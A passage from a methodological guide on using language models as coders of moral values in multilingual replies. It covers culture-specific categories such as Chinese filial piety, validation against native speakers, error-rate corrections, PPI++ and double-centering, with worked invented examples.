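| Coder B | 82% / 80% | 7% / 7% | 14.5% / 14.3% |

Coder A is slightly more accurate overall (92.3% against 91.8%), but it creates a false gap of 7 points between the languages. Coder B is worse in English but almost free of differential error, so it is the better coder for this comparison. Coder A is the better choice for a study of English replies alone.

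The coder that performs best in a pilot usually does so partly by chance, so its error rates there will be lower than its true error rates. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the pilot replies to choose the coder and the other half to measure its errors.

Researchers should choose the coder before they see any results from the main study, and record the model version, instructions, examples and codebook. Otherwise they may, even unintentionally, pick whichever coder shows the most interesting difference between languages. Abboud and colleagues took a similar precaution by finishing their analysis plans for the human check and the hidden-name test before collecting the data. If two coders do equally well in the pilot, researchers can name one as the main coder in advance and report the other's results as well.

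## When categories do not fit: moral values in Chinese and other culture-specific text

A coder can read a language well and still assign the wrong value, because a codebook from one culture may have no category that fits a value from another. Suppose the model under test answers the woman with the job offer in Chinese and quotes Confucius, *fumu zai, bu yuan you*, "while your parents are alive, do not travel far". Any leading model can translate the saying, but the coder still has to choose between care, authority and loyalty, even though the Chinese word for this duty, *xiao* (filial piety), covers all three.

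### Four ways to code Chinese text

Cheng and Hale (2026), in *Beyond English*, tested how well software finds the five moral foundations in Chinese. They used three sets of texts:

- 90 short descriptions of moral violations, which psychologists had written in English and native speakers translated and checked;
- 1,453 scenarios by 202 Chinese people, who each described what a foundation meant to them;
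- about 7,000 sentences from Chinese news sites, a fifth of which served as the test set.

The news sentences are the most realistic test, because nobody wrote them to illustrate a foundation.

Cheng and Hale tried four approaches. First, they translated the texts with Google Translate and applied English tools. The best of these on news was Mformer, a classifier trained on English texts. Second, they counted words from a Chinese moral dictionary. Third, they trained classifiers based on a multilingual model, XLM-T. Fourth, they gave Llama 3.1 the definitions of the foundations and three examples, and later trained the smaller 8B version on human-labeled English texts and their Chinese translations. The table shows the results on news, except for XLM-T's, which use a different measure.

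| Coder | Weighted F1 | Accuracy on labelled sentences | Share of sentences labelled | Correct, out of all sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mformer, English translation | 0.47 | 50% | 100% | 50% |
| Chinese dictionary | 0.43 | 45% | 64% | 29% |
| Llama 8B, English instructions | 0.53 | 54% | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 8B, Chinese instructions | 0.42 | 48% | 61% | 29% |
| Llama 70B, English instructions | 0.51 | 55% | 86% | 47% |
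| Llama 70B, Chinese instructions | 0.60 | 62% | 63% | 39% |
| Llama 8B after training, English instructions | 0.74 | 75% | 72% | 54% |

The trained Llama model has by far the highest F1 score, and Cheng and Hale conclude that language models are the best approach. But their scores leave out the sentences that a coder did not label. The trained model labelled only 72% of the sentences yet had an accuracy of 75%, which would be impossible if unlabelled sentences counted as mistakes. Every sentence in the test set has a value in the reference codes, so each unlabelled one is a miss.

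The last column includes these misses by multiplying accuracy by the share of sentences labelled. The trained Llama model got 54% of all the sentences right, and Mformer, working from a translation, got 50%. Mformer has an advantage on this test because it always picks a foundation. Many real replies express no moral value, so Mformer would produce false positives in a study of them. The test set contains no such texts, so it does not measure this error.

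The scoring was also lenient. Llama could name up to three foundations, and its answer counted as correct if any of them matched the single reference code. A coder that named three of the five foundations at random would be right 60% of the time under this rule. Cheng and Hale do not say how often Llama gave more than one label.

XLM-T was worse than Mformer at identifying values that were present, with an average F1 of 0.31 compared with 0.36. Its overall score of 0.63 ranks second among the four approaches, but that score averages five yes-or-no classifiers and mostly reflects how well they recognise that a value is absent.

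These models are old (Llama 3.1 came out in 2024), and today's leading models read Chinese far better, so the scores are a poor guide to how accurate a coder would be now. The pattern of mistakes is more informative, because poor Chinese comprehension alone does not seem to explain it.

### Good reading, wrong category

The trained Llama model did much better on the scenarios that Chinese people wrote on request than on the news, but only for some foundations.

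| Foundation | F1 on written scenarios | F1 on news sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Fairness | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| Loyalty | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Authority | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Sanctity | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The score for care did not fall, as it should have if the news were simply harder to read. Sanctity is rare in the news (3% of labels, compared with 16% in the scenarios), which would lower its F1 even for an equally good coder. Rarity explains much less of the drop for authority, which makes up 17% of the news labels and 23% of the scenario labels. A more likely reason is that the scenarios people wrote about authority on request fit the theory's idea of it more closely than the news labels do.

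Translation also cannot be the main reason for Mformer's low loyalty score on the translated news. Its F1 was 0.21, slightly below the 0.23 that random guessing would achieve, and Cheng and Hale see this as a sign that translation removed cultural meaning. But Mformer scored 0.71 for loyalty on the scenarios, which had gone through the same translation software, and Llama 8B, given the original news and Chinese instructions, scored only 0.16. Translation did damage some sentences. For example, it turned a phrase for favouring someone into "look towards".

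To find out what was going wrong, Cheng and Hale read 100 mislabelled texts, concentrating on authority, loyalty and sanctity. Llama understood slang and idioms better than the tools that relied on translation, but three kinds of disagreement with the reference codes remained:

- Llama often labelled filial piety only as care, while the native speakers' label was authority.
- It labelled sentences about government and officials as authority or fairness, while the native speakers' label was loyalty.
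- It rarely connected corrupt politicians or model civil servants with sanctity, as the native speakers often did.

The third is the least obvious to an English reader. In Chinese, an honest official is *qinglian*, and *qing* means clear or pure, so the word describes an official's honesty as a kind of cleanliness. Llama's instructions defined sanctity through disgust, contamination and the body as a temple, and included self-discipline among its virtues. A coder who followed that definition closely would think of sexual morality or religion before bribery.

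The instructions also told Llama to act as a native Chinese speaker and consider the Chinese cultural context, but it still made the errors. Neither instruction specified which category Chinese readers would choose for filial piety.

Training on more labelled text does not quickly fix the problem either. When Cheng and Hale trained Llama on up to 1,000 labelled news sentences in Chinese, its scores fell at first, and those for care, fairness and sanctity never fully recovered. They also tested Llama on 492 Italian tweets about immigration. With English instructions, its F1 for loyalty fell from 0.57 to 0.04 after training on English examples and their Italian translations. They suspect that the model learned an American view of morality from the English examples. But the same trained model scored 0.64 with Italian instructions, so it could evidently still recognise loyalty in Italian tweets,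 and a loss of cultural understanding does not fully explain the drop.

### Whose reading counts as correct

The reference codes for the news also rest on a series of choices, some of which favour the coder's side. The disagreement over filial piety therefore does not necessarily mean that Llama was wrong and the Chinese speakers were right.

The sentences come from *CoreValue* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which took its categories from the core socialist values rather than from moral foundations. The Communist Party put forward these twelve ideals, including patriotism, harmony and the rule of law, at its 18th congress in 2012. According to the Center for Strategic Translation's *Core Socialist Values*, party leaders hoped that such ideals would fill a moral vacuum left by the market economy and protect citizens against liberal ideology. Liu and colleagues kept eight values that individuals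 can act on: civility, justice, equality, the rule of law, patriotism, dedication to work, integrity and friendliness. They dropped freedom because almost any action could count as an example of it. They divided the eight values into 38 kinds of behaviour and had annotators label sentences from news sites, some of which exist to promote civic virtue or patriotism.

Cheng and Hale needed moral foundations instead, so they asked five native speakers with postgraduate degrees to assign each kind of behaviour to a foundation, and used the majority's choice. The speakers did not relabel individual sentences. If a majority put filial conduct under authority, a sentence about a son nursing his paralysed mother was labelled as authority, whether or not it mentioned obedience. A Chinese reader who saw only that sentence might well have chosen care, as Llama did.

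Liu and colleagues mention filial conduct towards elders when they subdivide friendliness, a category closer to care than to authority. So two groups of Chinese researchers working on the same sentences seem to have categorized filial piety differently.

The loyalty category shows how much the conversion could change. Liu and colleagues' annotators assigned patriotism 540 times, but the converted data contain 1,712 examples of loyalty. At least two-thirds of these must come from other values, probably including dedication to work. An English classifier built on a definition of loyalty as standing by one's group would miss a story about a hard-working civil servant. In that case, the low scores show that the two definitions of loyalty differ, without showing that the classifier made an error.

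The conversion also assigned each text only one foundation, although Liu and colleagues had found two or more values in 1,128 of their 6,994 sentences (16%). With a single reference code, a coder that names another value in the sentence gets no credit for it.

Coding each text directly removes the need for conversion, but coders still disagree. Cao, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *The Moral Foundations Weibo Corpus*, had three trained students label 25,671 posts from Weibo, a Chinese social media site. The students' agreement (kappa) was 0.92 on posts about protecting animals but only 0.45 on posts about people's livelihoods. Posts often received several labels, but Cao and colleagues kept only the most significant one. They also classed 55% of the posts as non-moral, a group that Cheng and Hale's test sets leave out. Qwen 2, although a Chinese model, scored well below GPT-4 on this task, with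 an F1 of 0.38 compared with 0.60.

Native speakers are the best judges of what a reply conveys to people who share their language. Whether that meaning should be coded as authority depends on the purpose of the codebook. If the purpose is to record how Chinese readers would describe a model's replies, the category native speakers choose is correct by definition. If the purpose is to find out whether a model expresses more authority in Chinese than in English, coders have to apply the same rule to both languages, and native speakers of one language cannot set that rule alone.

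The rule for coding family duty can change the reported gap between languages. In an invented example, 10% of a model's replies in each language tell the user to obey a boss or an official. Another 20% of the Chinese replies and 5% of the English ones urge the user to look after their parents. If coders count family duty as care, authority appears in 10% of replies in both languages. If they count it as authority, the figures are 30% in Chinese and 15% in English. If Chinese coders count it as authority and English coders count it as care, the figures are 30% and 10%. The reported gap is therefore 0, 15 or 20 percentage points, even though the coders read every reply correctly.

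### Local consensus and open controversy

Values can also fail to fit a codebook because of its assumptions about which questions are still open. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* asks models to judge whether the values in an answer are appropriate, rather than to name those values, across 4,750 question-answer pairs in 14 languages. Native speakers first decided whether each issue was a matter of consensus or of legitimate disagreement. An answer on a consensus issue must uphold the accepted norm, while an answer on a disputed issue must present several views fairly.

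Some models interpreted the answers correctly but misclassified the issue. One Urdu question was whether the system would improve if women were removed from jobs. The answer rejected the idea and defended women's right to work. Claude Opus 4.6 marked it as inappropriate because it left out conservative religious arguments, while the native speakers saw no need to balance a discriminatory premise. Claude also penalised Urdu answers for not citing Islamic law, although the codebook only required them to respect local laws and feelings. GPT-5.4 made a similar mistake in Spanish when it required opposing views on gender equality and reproductive rights.

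Models made the opposite mistake in other languages. Gemini 3 Flash accepted Japanese answers that opened with *ichiri aru* ("there is some merit to this view") in response to claims such as elderly people being a burden on social security. The annotators considered this opening concession unacceptable whatever followed, though a reader might take it as a polite way to begin a disagreement. The model's and annotators' judgments probably differ over how much the phrase should count rather than what it means.

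These reference codes are also limited because a language is often too broad a unit for deciding what counts as consensus. The study justifies its Spanish labels by citing law and public opinion in Spain, but Spanish is also the language of El Salvador, which bans abortion completely. GPT-5.4's request for opposing views on reproductive rights is a mistake by Spain's standards, but perhaps not by those of every Spanish-speaking country.

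Language models also influenced the labels. When the annotators accepted an answer but at least four of five models rejected it, the annotators reviewed it again. No such check applied to answers the annotators had rejected. The final labels may therefore be somewhat stricter than the native speakers' first judgments, and closer to the models'.

### Fluency without cultural knowledge

Two other studies from 2026 measure cultural accuracy (whether a text gets a culture right) rather than accuracy in coding values. They are still relevant because a coder that doesn't know what a custom means is unlikely to know which value it expresses.

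*JuICE* (2026) asked models to find cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 stories, lists of ideas and pieces of advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. One Indonesian story describes jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but many Indonesians associate it with funerals and ceremonies. The best of the ten models in the main comparison, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored an F1 of 0.51 against errors that native speakers had confirmed. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.44, but newer models have since overtaken all three.

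The six best models found 38% to 69% of factual errors about a culture, but only 25% to 55% of errors of connotation, such as the one about jasmine, and 19% to 31% of cases in which the text left out essential cultural context. Values often depend on connotation and context, since a reply may recommend a custom without giving the reason people follow it.

The F1 scores are low partly because *JuICE* counts an error only if all the native speakers who checked it agreed. Some of the models' apparent false alarms may therefore be real errors that one person did not recognise. Earlier Gemini and GPT models also proposed some of the errors on the list, which may give newer Gemini and GPT models an advantage. No model found more than 48% of the errors that people had identified themselves.

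In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) separated fluency from cultural knowledge more directly. Eight models answered open questions in English and Igbo about the customs of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria. A native-speaking linguist scored the answers, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored those of the other seven models. The linguist and Gemini agreed almost perfectly on the quality of the language (weighted kappa 0.83), but very little on whether the answers were culturally accurate (kappa below 0.12). Gemini consistently scored cultural accuracy too high.

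Only one person provided the human scores, and Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old. Correct answers were also very rare, at no more than 7% in any condition, which by itself tends to lower kappa. Even so, the contrast suggests that selecting a coder by its command of the language is risky, because researchers who tested Gemini only on whether it could tell good Igbo from bad would have thought it an excellent judge.

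Translation into English would not have solved the problem. Six of the eight models scored so low on cultural truth when questioned in English that their scores in Igbo were not significantly different. These scores were for the models' own answers, not their coding of someone else's text, but a model that can't explain a custom in English will probably not recognise its meaning in an English translation.

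Uzor and colleagues also found that models could choose a correct answer but fail to explain it. On the same questions, GPT-4o mini picked the right one of four options 87% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Choosing a label from a codebook resembles answering a multiple-choice question, so a coder may pick the right value for the wrong reason and then miscode the next reply. In one of the study's proverbs, a family shares its resources first among the extended family and then within the household. A coder that identified only the theme of sharing might choose fairness and miss that the order of precedence makes the proverb about family.

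### Revising the codebook

Researchers first need to know whether a wrong label comes from the coder's reading or from the codebook. They can ask the coder to explain in a sentence what the reply recommends and why before choosing a label. Native speakers then check the explanation and the label separately. If they reject the explanation, the coder has misread the reply, and researchers need a better coder or more cultural background in the instructions. If they accept the explanation but reject the label, the codebook needs to change.

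Native speakers should help write the codebook as well as check its results. Someone who joins only at the validation stage can say that "authority" is the wrong label for a reply but cannot add a category that fits. Liu and colleagues read real sentences, grouped similar behaviour and subdivided the eight values accordingly. *CVC* (2025) derived 50 narrower values from the twelve official ones. Both schemes describe what the Chinese state promotes, so a study of what Chinese readers see in a model's replies should also draw on ordinary readers.

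Translating an English codebook does not ensure that its categories fit text from another culture. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) translated an English dictionary of moral words into five languages, translated it back and had native speakers check doubtful entries. The average similarity scores ranged from 0.81 for Hindi to 0.68 for Arabic. Such a check can show that a word has kept its dictionary meaning, but not which behaviour the word covers. For example, *xiao* comes back as "filial piety" every time, but the coder still doesn't know whether to code it as care or authority.

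Local examples can settle that. An entry for the advice about parents might read as follows:

- **Filial duty:** the reply treats being someone's child as a reason to act.
- **Chinese example:** "While your parents are alive, do not travel far."
- **English example:** "She raised you, so you owe her a visit."
- **Exclude:** advice to consult parents only because they know the industry.
- **Add care** if the reply mentions the parents' health or comfort, and **add authority** if it says that the parents should decide.

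The examples given to a coder need to include subtle cases. In *JuICE*, adding definitions and examples of every type of error to Gemma 4's instructions raised the share of subtle errors it found by 6.8 percentage points. When the examples showed only obvious errors, it found fewer subtle ones in four of the five categories. But with the full set of definitions and examples, it also flagged more things that were not errors, so precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52 and F1 rose by only about 0.01.

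Allowing several labels suits filial piety better than forcing coders to choose one, but it needs stricter scoring than Cheng and Hale used, because otherwise a coder can improve its score by adding labels. It is safer to treat each value as a separate yes-or-no question, which Cheng and Hale also recommend, and to measure hits and false positives for each one.

A codebook also needs an "other" category for replies that express a value not on the list. Liu and colleagues excluded such sentences from their data. One described a person who secretly collected classmates' discarded pencils from the bin to save money, which shows thrift, a value not among their eight. Their scheme covered 96% of a sample of news sentences, but they had already limited the sample to sentences based on those eight values. Researchers studying a model's replies can't select their material this way. Liu and colleagues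 are considering an "other" category for sentences that don't fit.

A codebook needs separate codes for "other" and "no value". Llama's instructions distinguished texts that express none of the foundations from texts that fit none of them, but the published results combine the two. If a coder uses "other" for 4% of English replies and 15% of Chinese ones, the codebook probably fits Chinese worse, and native speakers can read the Chinese replies coded "other" to see which categories are missing.

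Researchers who combine specific codes into broad values should keep the specific codes in the published data. A reader can then count "filial duty" first as care and then as authority, and check whether the languages still differ. Any new category must apply to every language in the study, even if it came from only one of them, because a "filial duty" label that exists only in the Chinese codebook would guarantee a difference from English.

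A revised codebook may improve coding accuracy in one language and reduce it in another. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment*, a fuller rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 57% to 79% in Chinese but lowered it from 83% to 68% in Spanish. Under that rubric, an answer had to pass every one of several checks to count as appropriate. Across all languages, GPT-5.2 rejected 95% of the inappropriate answers, up from 58%, but accepted only 37% of the appropriate ones, down from 92%. Researchers therefore have to remeasure hit rates and false-positive rates in every language after each revision, using replies that were not used to draft it.

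## Checking codes against native speakers and correcting the result

To learn how often a coder errs in Hindi, researchers must have Hindi speakers code some of the same replies. They can then use these reference codes to decide whether the coder is good enough and to correct the shares it reports. Both uses depend on how the researchers collect the reference codes.

### Collecting the reference codes

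The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the model's own replies in each language, for example 200, from the replies the study will analyse.
2. Have at least two native speakers code the originals separately, using the coder's codebook but without seeing its labels or an English translation.
3. Measure how often the two agree, then settle their differences through discussion or a third native speaker. Keep the first codes.
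4. Compare the coder's labels with the settled codes, and calculate the hit rate and false-positive rate for each value in each language.

Hiding the coder's labels matters because people tend to accept a plausible suggestion. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) gave subjective coding tasks to 410 annotators, some of whom saw labels suggested by a language model. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster. Annotators often adopted the suggested labels, which changed how common each label was. Language models also scored significantly higher when evaluated against the resulting labels. In a study of values, the same effect would make the coder's errors look rarer than they are.

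In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026), which studies moral judgements in English and Chinese, two bilingual co-authors scored 40 mostly difficult cases using the same rubric as the models. They had no practice round and did not see the models' scores, so their codes were independent of the models'. But 40 cases are too few to estimate error rates, and co-authors know what their paper is testing.

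*Pushback in a Haystack* gave its non-English annotators suggested labels because training all ten annotators to catch the relevant phrases would have taken too long. These phrases are scarce, and annotators often disagreed because one of them had missed a phrase that they accepted once they saw it. A safer solution is to let native speakers code alone first, then show them each other's codes so they can fix oversights.

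That study's sample was also not random, because the team used Gemini 3.5 Flash with a simple prompt to find lines likely to contain relevant phrases. The team then tested the same model as the coder on that sample. The test may therefore underrepresent phrases that Gemini tends to overlook, which would make Gemini's hit rate look too high.

A random sample of 200 replies will contain only about four examples of a value that appears in 2% of them. To find more, researchers can check extra replies that the coder labelled with the value, but they have to weight the results. Suppose a coder finds filial piety in 500 of 10,000 Hindi replies. Native speakers read 100 of those 500 and find it in 60, then read 100 of the other 9,500 and find it in 2. Judging by the raw counts, the coder appears to have caught 60 of 62 cases, a hit rate of 97%. But the 60 represent 300 replies and the 2 represent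 190, so the coder caught only about 300 of 490, or 61%. The estimate of 190 is based on only two replies, so native speakers should spend most of any extra time on replies that the coder did not label.

### How multilingual studies check their judges

Many published studies skip some of these steps. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviewed papers in the ACL Anthology, a large archive of language technology research, and found 650 that mention language models as judges. Of these, 33 used them in multilingual settings or for languages with few digital resources. Most of these judges assessed quality or correctness rather than values.

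Of the 33 studies, 23 compared the judge with people or an answer key in at least one language. Two checked only whether the judge was consistent, and eight did neither. Of the 23, two made the comparison only in English, three in only some of their languages, and three reported a figure without saying which languages it covered. So at most 15 of the 33 checked the judge in every language they used.

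Some of those 15 reported a single figure for all their languages combined. Dinh and colleagues (2024) had models grade exam answers in English and German, and reported a very high correlation with expert graders (0.948) across both languages. That figure doesn't show whether the German grades were as accurate as the English ones.

Other studies carried over results from English. Mendonca and colleagues (2024) built a judge for dialogue in five languages but compared it with human ratings only on an existing English dataset. Boughorbel and Hawasly (2023) translated an English test into Arabic and relied on GPT-4's agreement of about 85% with people on the English original. Duwal and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o as the only judge of Nepali text and justified this by citing earlier work on its multilingual abilities.

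The studies with more detailed results show why this is risky. Watts and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4's judgments with people's in ten Indian languages. Kappa averaged 0.49 when GPT-4 chose between two answers but 0.31 when it assessed one at a time, and on the second task agreement was especially low in Bengali and Odia. Rolshoven and colleagues (2025) had a model assess legal summaries in German, French and Italian. Its scores correlated with lawyers' scores at 0.27 to 0.30 on concrete features, such as the legal articles cited, but at only 0.07 on subjective ones, such as clarity. These models are old, but value labels are also subjective, and a newer model's results in English may be just as poor a guide to how well it codes Bengali.

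### Solving for the true share

Once researchers know a coder's hit rate (s) and false-positive rate (f) in a language, they can solve the error formula for the true share (p):

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

In the invented case where the coder mistakes Hindi politeness for deference, it reports deference in 43% of the Hindi replies (q = 0.43), with s = 0.85 and f = 0.25. The corrected share is (0.43 − 0.25) / (0.85 − 0.25) = 0.18 / 0.60 = 0.30, the same as in English. The formula can also recover a difference that the coder's errors hide. When the coder misses implicit deference, the formula corrects its reported share of 30.5% to (0.305 − 0.06) / (0.55 − 0.06) = 0.50.

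The error rates must be measured in the same language as the replies. With the English rates of 0.90 and 0.05, the first Hindi figure would become (0.43 − 0.05) / 0.85 = 0.45, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.43. Fiedler found the same problem in the biology test where the judge wrongly ranked Gemma below Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened that false gap from 12.7 points to 33.

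Researchers also have to estimate s and f from a limited sample. Suppose native speakers find deference in 60 of 200 Hindi replies, and the coder labels 51 of those 60 and 35 of the other 140. This gives s = 0.85 and f = 0.25, but another 200 replies would give slightly different rates. Lee and colleagues provide a 95% interval that accounts for this. Without its small-sample adjustments, it is:

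p ± 1.96 × √[q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f)/m₀ + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)

Here n is the number of replies the coder labelled, m₁ is the number of positive reference codes (60), and m₀ is the number of negative ones (140). If n is very large, the first term is close to zero and the margin is 1.96 × 0.029 / 0.60, or about 0.095, so the interval runs from roughly 0.20 to 0.40.

With 200 English reference codes, the estimated English share would be 30%, plus or minus 4 points, and the estimated gap between the languages would be zero, plus or minus about 10 points. That would rule out a 15-point gap, but the model could still be 5 points more or less deferential in Hindi than in English. Halving the margin on the gap would take about four times as many reference codes, or 800 per language, however many replies the coder labels.

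### When native speakers' codes are enough

In this example, the corrected Hindi estimate is less precise than one based on the native speakers' labels alone. They found deference in 60 of 200 replies, which gives an estimate of 30% with a margin of error of 6.4 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction is more precise than the same number of human codes. A coder that is equally accurate on replies with and without the value has to be right more than about 85% of the time. At 90% accuracy, the correction is better only for values that appear in 17% to 83% of replies, which excludes most values. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. None was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 was fairly close, but even GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

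Combining the human codes with the coder's labels usually works better. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the correction with prediction-powered inference, which starts from the coder's share and subtracts its average error on the checked replies. A refined version, called PPI++, adjusts how much weight the coder gets:

estimate = native speakers' share + λ × (coder's share in all replies − its share in the checked replies)

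The weight λ is close to 1 when an excellent coder has labelled many replies and close to 0 when the coder is useless, so a bad coder does little harm to the estimate. Chen and colleagues proved that PPI++ makes the most efficient use of yes-or-no labels in large samples. The table shows the 95% margins, in percentage points, for the invented example, with 200 reference codes per language and a very large number of replies labelled by the coder.

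| Method | English | Hindi | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers' codes alone | 6.4 | 6.4 | 9.0 |
| Correction with s and f | 4.0 | 9.5 | 10.3 |
| PPI++ | 3.4 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

PPI++ requires the checked replies to be representative of the whole set. Lee and colleagues show that the correction with s and f still works if the value is more common in the checked replies than in the study, provided that the coder's error rates are the same in both. This correction is therefore better for researchers who reuse reference codes from a pilot, while PPI++ is better for those who check a fresh random sample.

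All these intervals also assume that the replies are independent, which they aren't if the model answered each prompt several times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) dealt with a similar problem when GPT-5.4 judged whether items from different reviewers of the same scientific paper were similar. It drew a new random set of papers 10,000 times, varied the judge's error rates randomly each time, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the results formed the interval. A study of values could do the same by resampling prompts.

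### When the correction breaks down

The correction divides by s − f, so it magnifies small errors when the two rates are close. If a coder finds deference in 35% of the replies that express it and 25% of those that don't, an error of one point in the reported share becomes an error of 10 points in the corrected share. If the two rates are equal, the labels carry no information and the correction is undefined. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) therefore lists s > f as an assumption.

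On Fiedler's biology questions, for example, the interval for s − f included zero for Gemma's answers, so the judge may have been no better than guessing. When Fiedler used separate error rates for each model, the corrected gap was close to zero, but its interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of the true 4.8. Fiedler recommends weakening the claim in such cases rather than choosing whichever method gives the most favourable result.

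The correction is unreliable for rare values, even when the coder is good. In the earlier filial piety example, with a false-positive rate of 5% and no misses, the reported 6.9% becomes (0.069 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 2%. If the false-positive rate estimated from the reference codes were 6% instead, the corrected figure would be 1%, and at 7% it would be negative. Errors of one or two points in this estimate are common with 200 reference codes. For a value this rare, researchers may be able to say only that it appears in fewer than a few percent of replies.

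### When native speakers disagree

The correction treats the native speakers' codes as correct, but native speakers often disagree about values. In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (2026), twelve annotators coded 1,000 Russian texts, with two annotators choosing the most prominent of Schwartz's ten values in each text. The two chose the same value for 62.4% of the texts (kappa = 0.58).

The study compared the two annotators' choices with the labels that two language models had agreed on. At least one annotator chose the models' label for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61.1%. These figures imply that when the annotators agreed with each other, they chose the models' label 98% of the time (611 of 624 texts). The models' labels matched only 78% of the annotators' individual choices. The same labels can therefore look almost perfect or fairly poor, depending on how a study handles disagreement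 between annotators.

Dropping disputed replies makes the coder look more accurate, because those replies are usually the difficult ones. In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), which coded the morals of stories for Schwartz's values, coders tended to agree on explicit morals, such as those about cooperation or sacrifice, but disagreed more on abstract ones that could fit several values. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* had a third native speaker settle disagreements but replaced any item whose annotations could not be reconciled. That is reasonable when building a benchmark, but in a validation sample it would remove the replies the coder is most likely to get wrong.

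That study also checked its annotators with items that an earlier screening had flagged as very likely to be inappropriate. It considered the annotations for a language satisfactory if native speakers rejected more than 95% of these items. This catches annotators who accept too many items, but an annotator who rejected everything would pass.

Statistical correction cannot settle a real disagreement between native speakers. If one Hindi speaker finds deference in 60 of 200 replies and another finds it in 80, the corrected share will be about 30% or 40%, depending on whose codes researchers use. Researchers should calculate both shares and report a difference between languages only if it appears with both sets of codes. They may also need to change the codebook if the speakers disagree about which category a value belongs in.

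A difference in strictness between the Hindi and English annotators is harder to notice, because the two annotators in each language may still agree well with each other. If the Hindi pair needs less evidence to call a reply deferential, correcting the coder's labels to match the annotators' will create a false gap between the languages. Bilingual speakers can test for this by coding some replies in both languages.

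### Coding the same replies by several routes

Reference codes show how well one method of coding works. To see how much their findings depend on that method, researchers also code the same replies in other reasonable ways, for example with a second coder or from English translations, and check which results change.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, show how much the choice of model and instructions can affect a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 language models and several versions of the instructions, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, the conclusion differed from the one based on human labels about 31% of the time. By choosing among these models and instructions, a researcher could have produced a false positive for 94.4% of the hypotheses with no real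 effect. For 68.3% of the real effects, some combination of model and instructions gave a statistically significant result in the opposite direction.

These models are now old, and better ones should make fewer mistakes. But neither good validation scores nor high agreement between human annotators removed the risk of error. Error rates were highest, approaching 70%, for results close to the threshold for statistical significance. Using 100 human labels alone reduced false positives to about 10%, although such a small sample will miss many real effects.

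An invented comparison of four languages shows what to report. The figures are the percentage of replies that each route labels as deferential.

| Route | English | German | Hindi | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main coder, original text | 30 | 27 | 43 | 38 |
| Main coder, English translation | 30 | 28 | 33 | 37 |
| Second coder, original text | 26 | 22 | 31 | 39 |

Arabic is 7 to 13 points above English on every route. Hindi is also above English, but by 3 to 13 points, so the size of that gap is uncertain. Hindi ranks first on one route and second on the others, so the results don't justify calling either Hindi or Arabic more deferential than the other. A full comparison would give these ranges for every value and count how many pairs of languages switch order between routes.

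Routes can agree because they share an error, so comparing them does not replace checking codes against native speakers. Researchers can combine the two checks by correcting each route with its own error rates. The corrected shares should then agree within their margins of error, because they all estimate the same true share. If they disagree, the error rates from the checked sample probably don't hold for the rest of the replies.

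### Double-centering

Some researchers try to remove differences between languages without any human codes. In *Rank Reversal in Multilingual LLM Judges*, Mahmood, Abdaljalil and Kurban (2026) had six models score the same software tasks in eight languages on a scale from 0 to 100. In 7 of the 15 pairs of models, the model that gave higher scores changed with the language. GPT-4o's average score was 36 points above GPT-5.4's in English but 11 points below it in Spanish.

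Their method, double-centering, measures how far a coder's average in a language departs from what its overall generosity and the language's overall average would predict:

adjustment = coder's average in the language − coder's average across languages − language's average across coders + overall average

Researchers subtract this adjustment from the coder's scores in that language. Suppose coder A's deference scores average 3.0 in English and 3.6 in Hindi, and coder B's average 3.2 and 3.4. Coder A's adjustment for Hindi is 3.6 − 3.3 − 3.5 + 3.3 = 0.1. After all the adjustments, both coders' scores average 3.1 in English and 3.5 in Hindi.

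After double-centering, both coders score Hindi 0.4 points higher, which is the average of their original gaps of 0.6 and 0.2. If the replies are equally deferential, the whole 0.4 is an error that double-centering does not remove. Mahmood and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that correcting a bias common to all the coders requires human labels or another trusted reference. If coder A had been right about Hindi, the adjustment would also have made coder A's scores less accurate.

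Double-centering made the order of the six models much more consistent between languages. On tasks not used to calculate the adjustments, the average rank correlation rose from 0.65 to 0.90. In a second test, with five models and seven languages, it rose from 0.43 to 0.90. On the data used to calculate the adjustments, the method itself makes the order identical in every language, so the evidence that the differences between models are stable comes from the new tasks. Those results don't show that the adjusted scores are right.

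The evidence on accuracy is weaker. In the second test, Mahmood and colleagues averaged the five models' preferences between two answers and compared the average with human preferences. Agreement rose from 68.7% to 76.6% after double-centering. This is hard to explain, because the adjustments for each language add up to zero across the models and should cancel out in a plain average. Ties may be responsible, since the researchers counted them as disagreements and a tiny rounding difference could break one.

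Double-centering is still useful in a route comparison for spotting a coder that treats one language differently from the others. It requires every coder to score the same items in every language, and Mahmood and colleagues recommend at least three models and 30 items. Even with 55 items, their margin of error was about 10 points out of 100.

### Subtracting language averages

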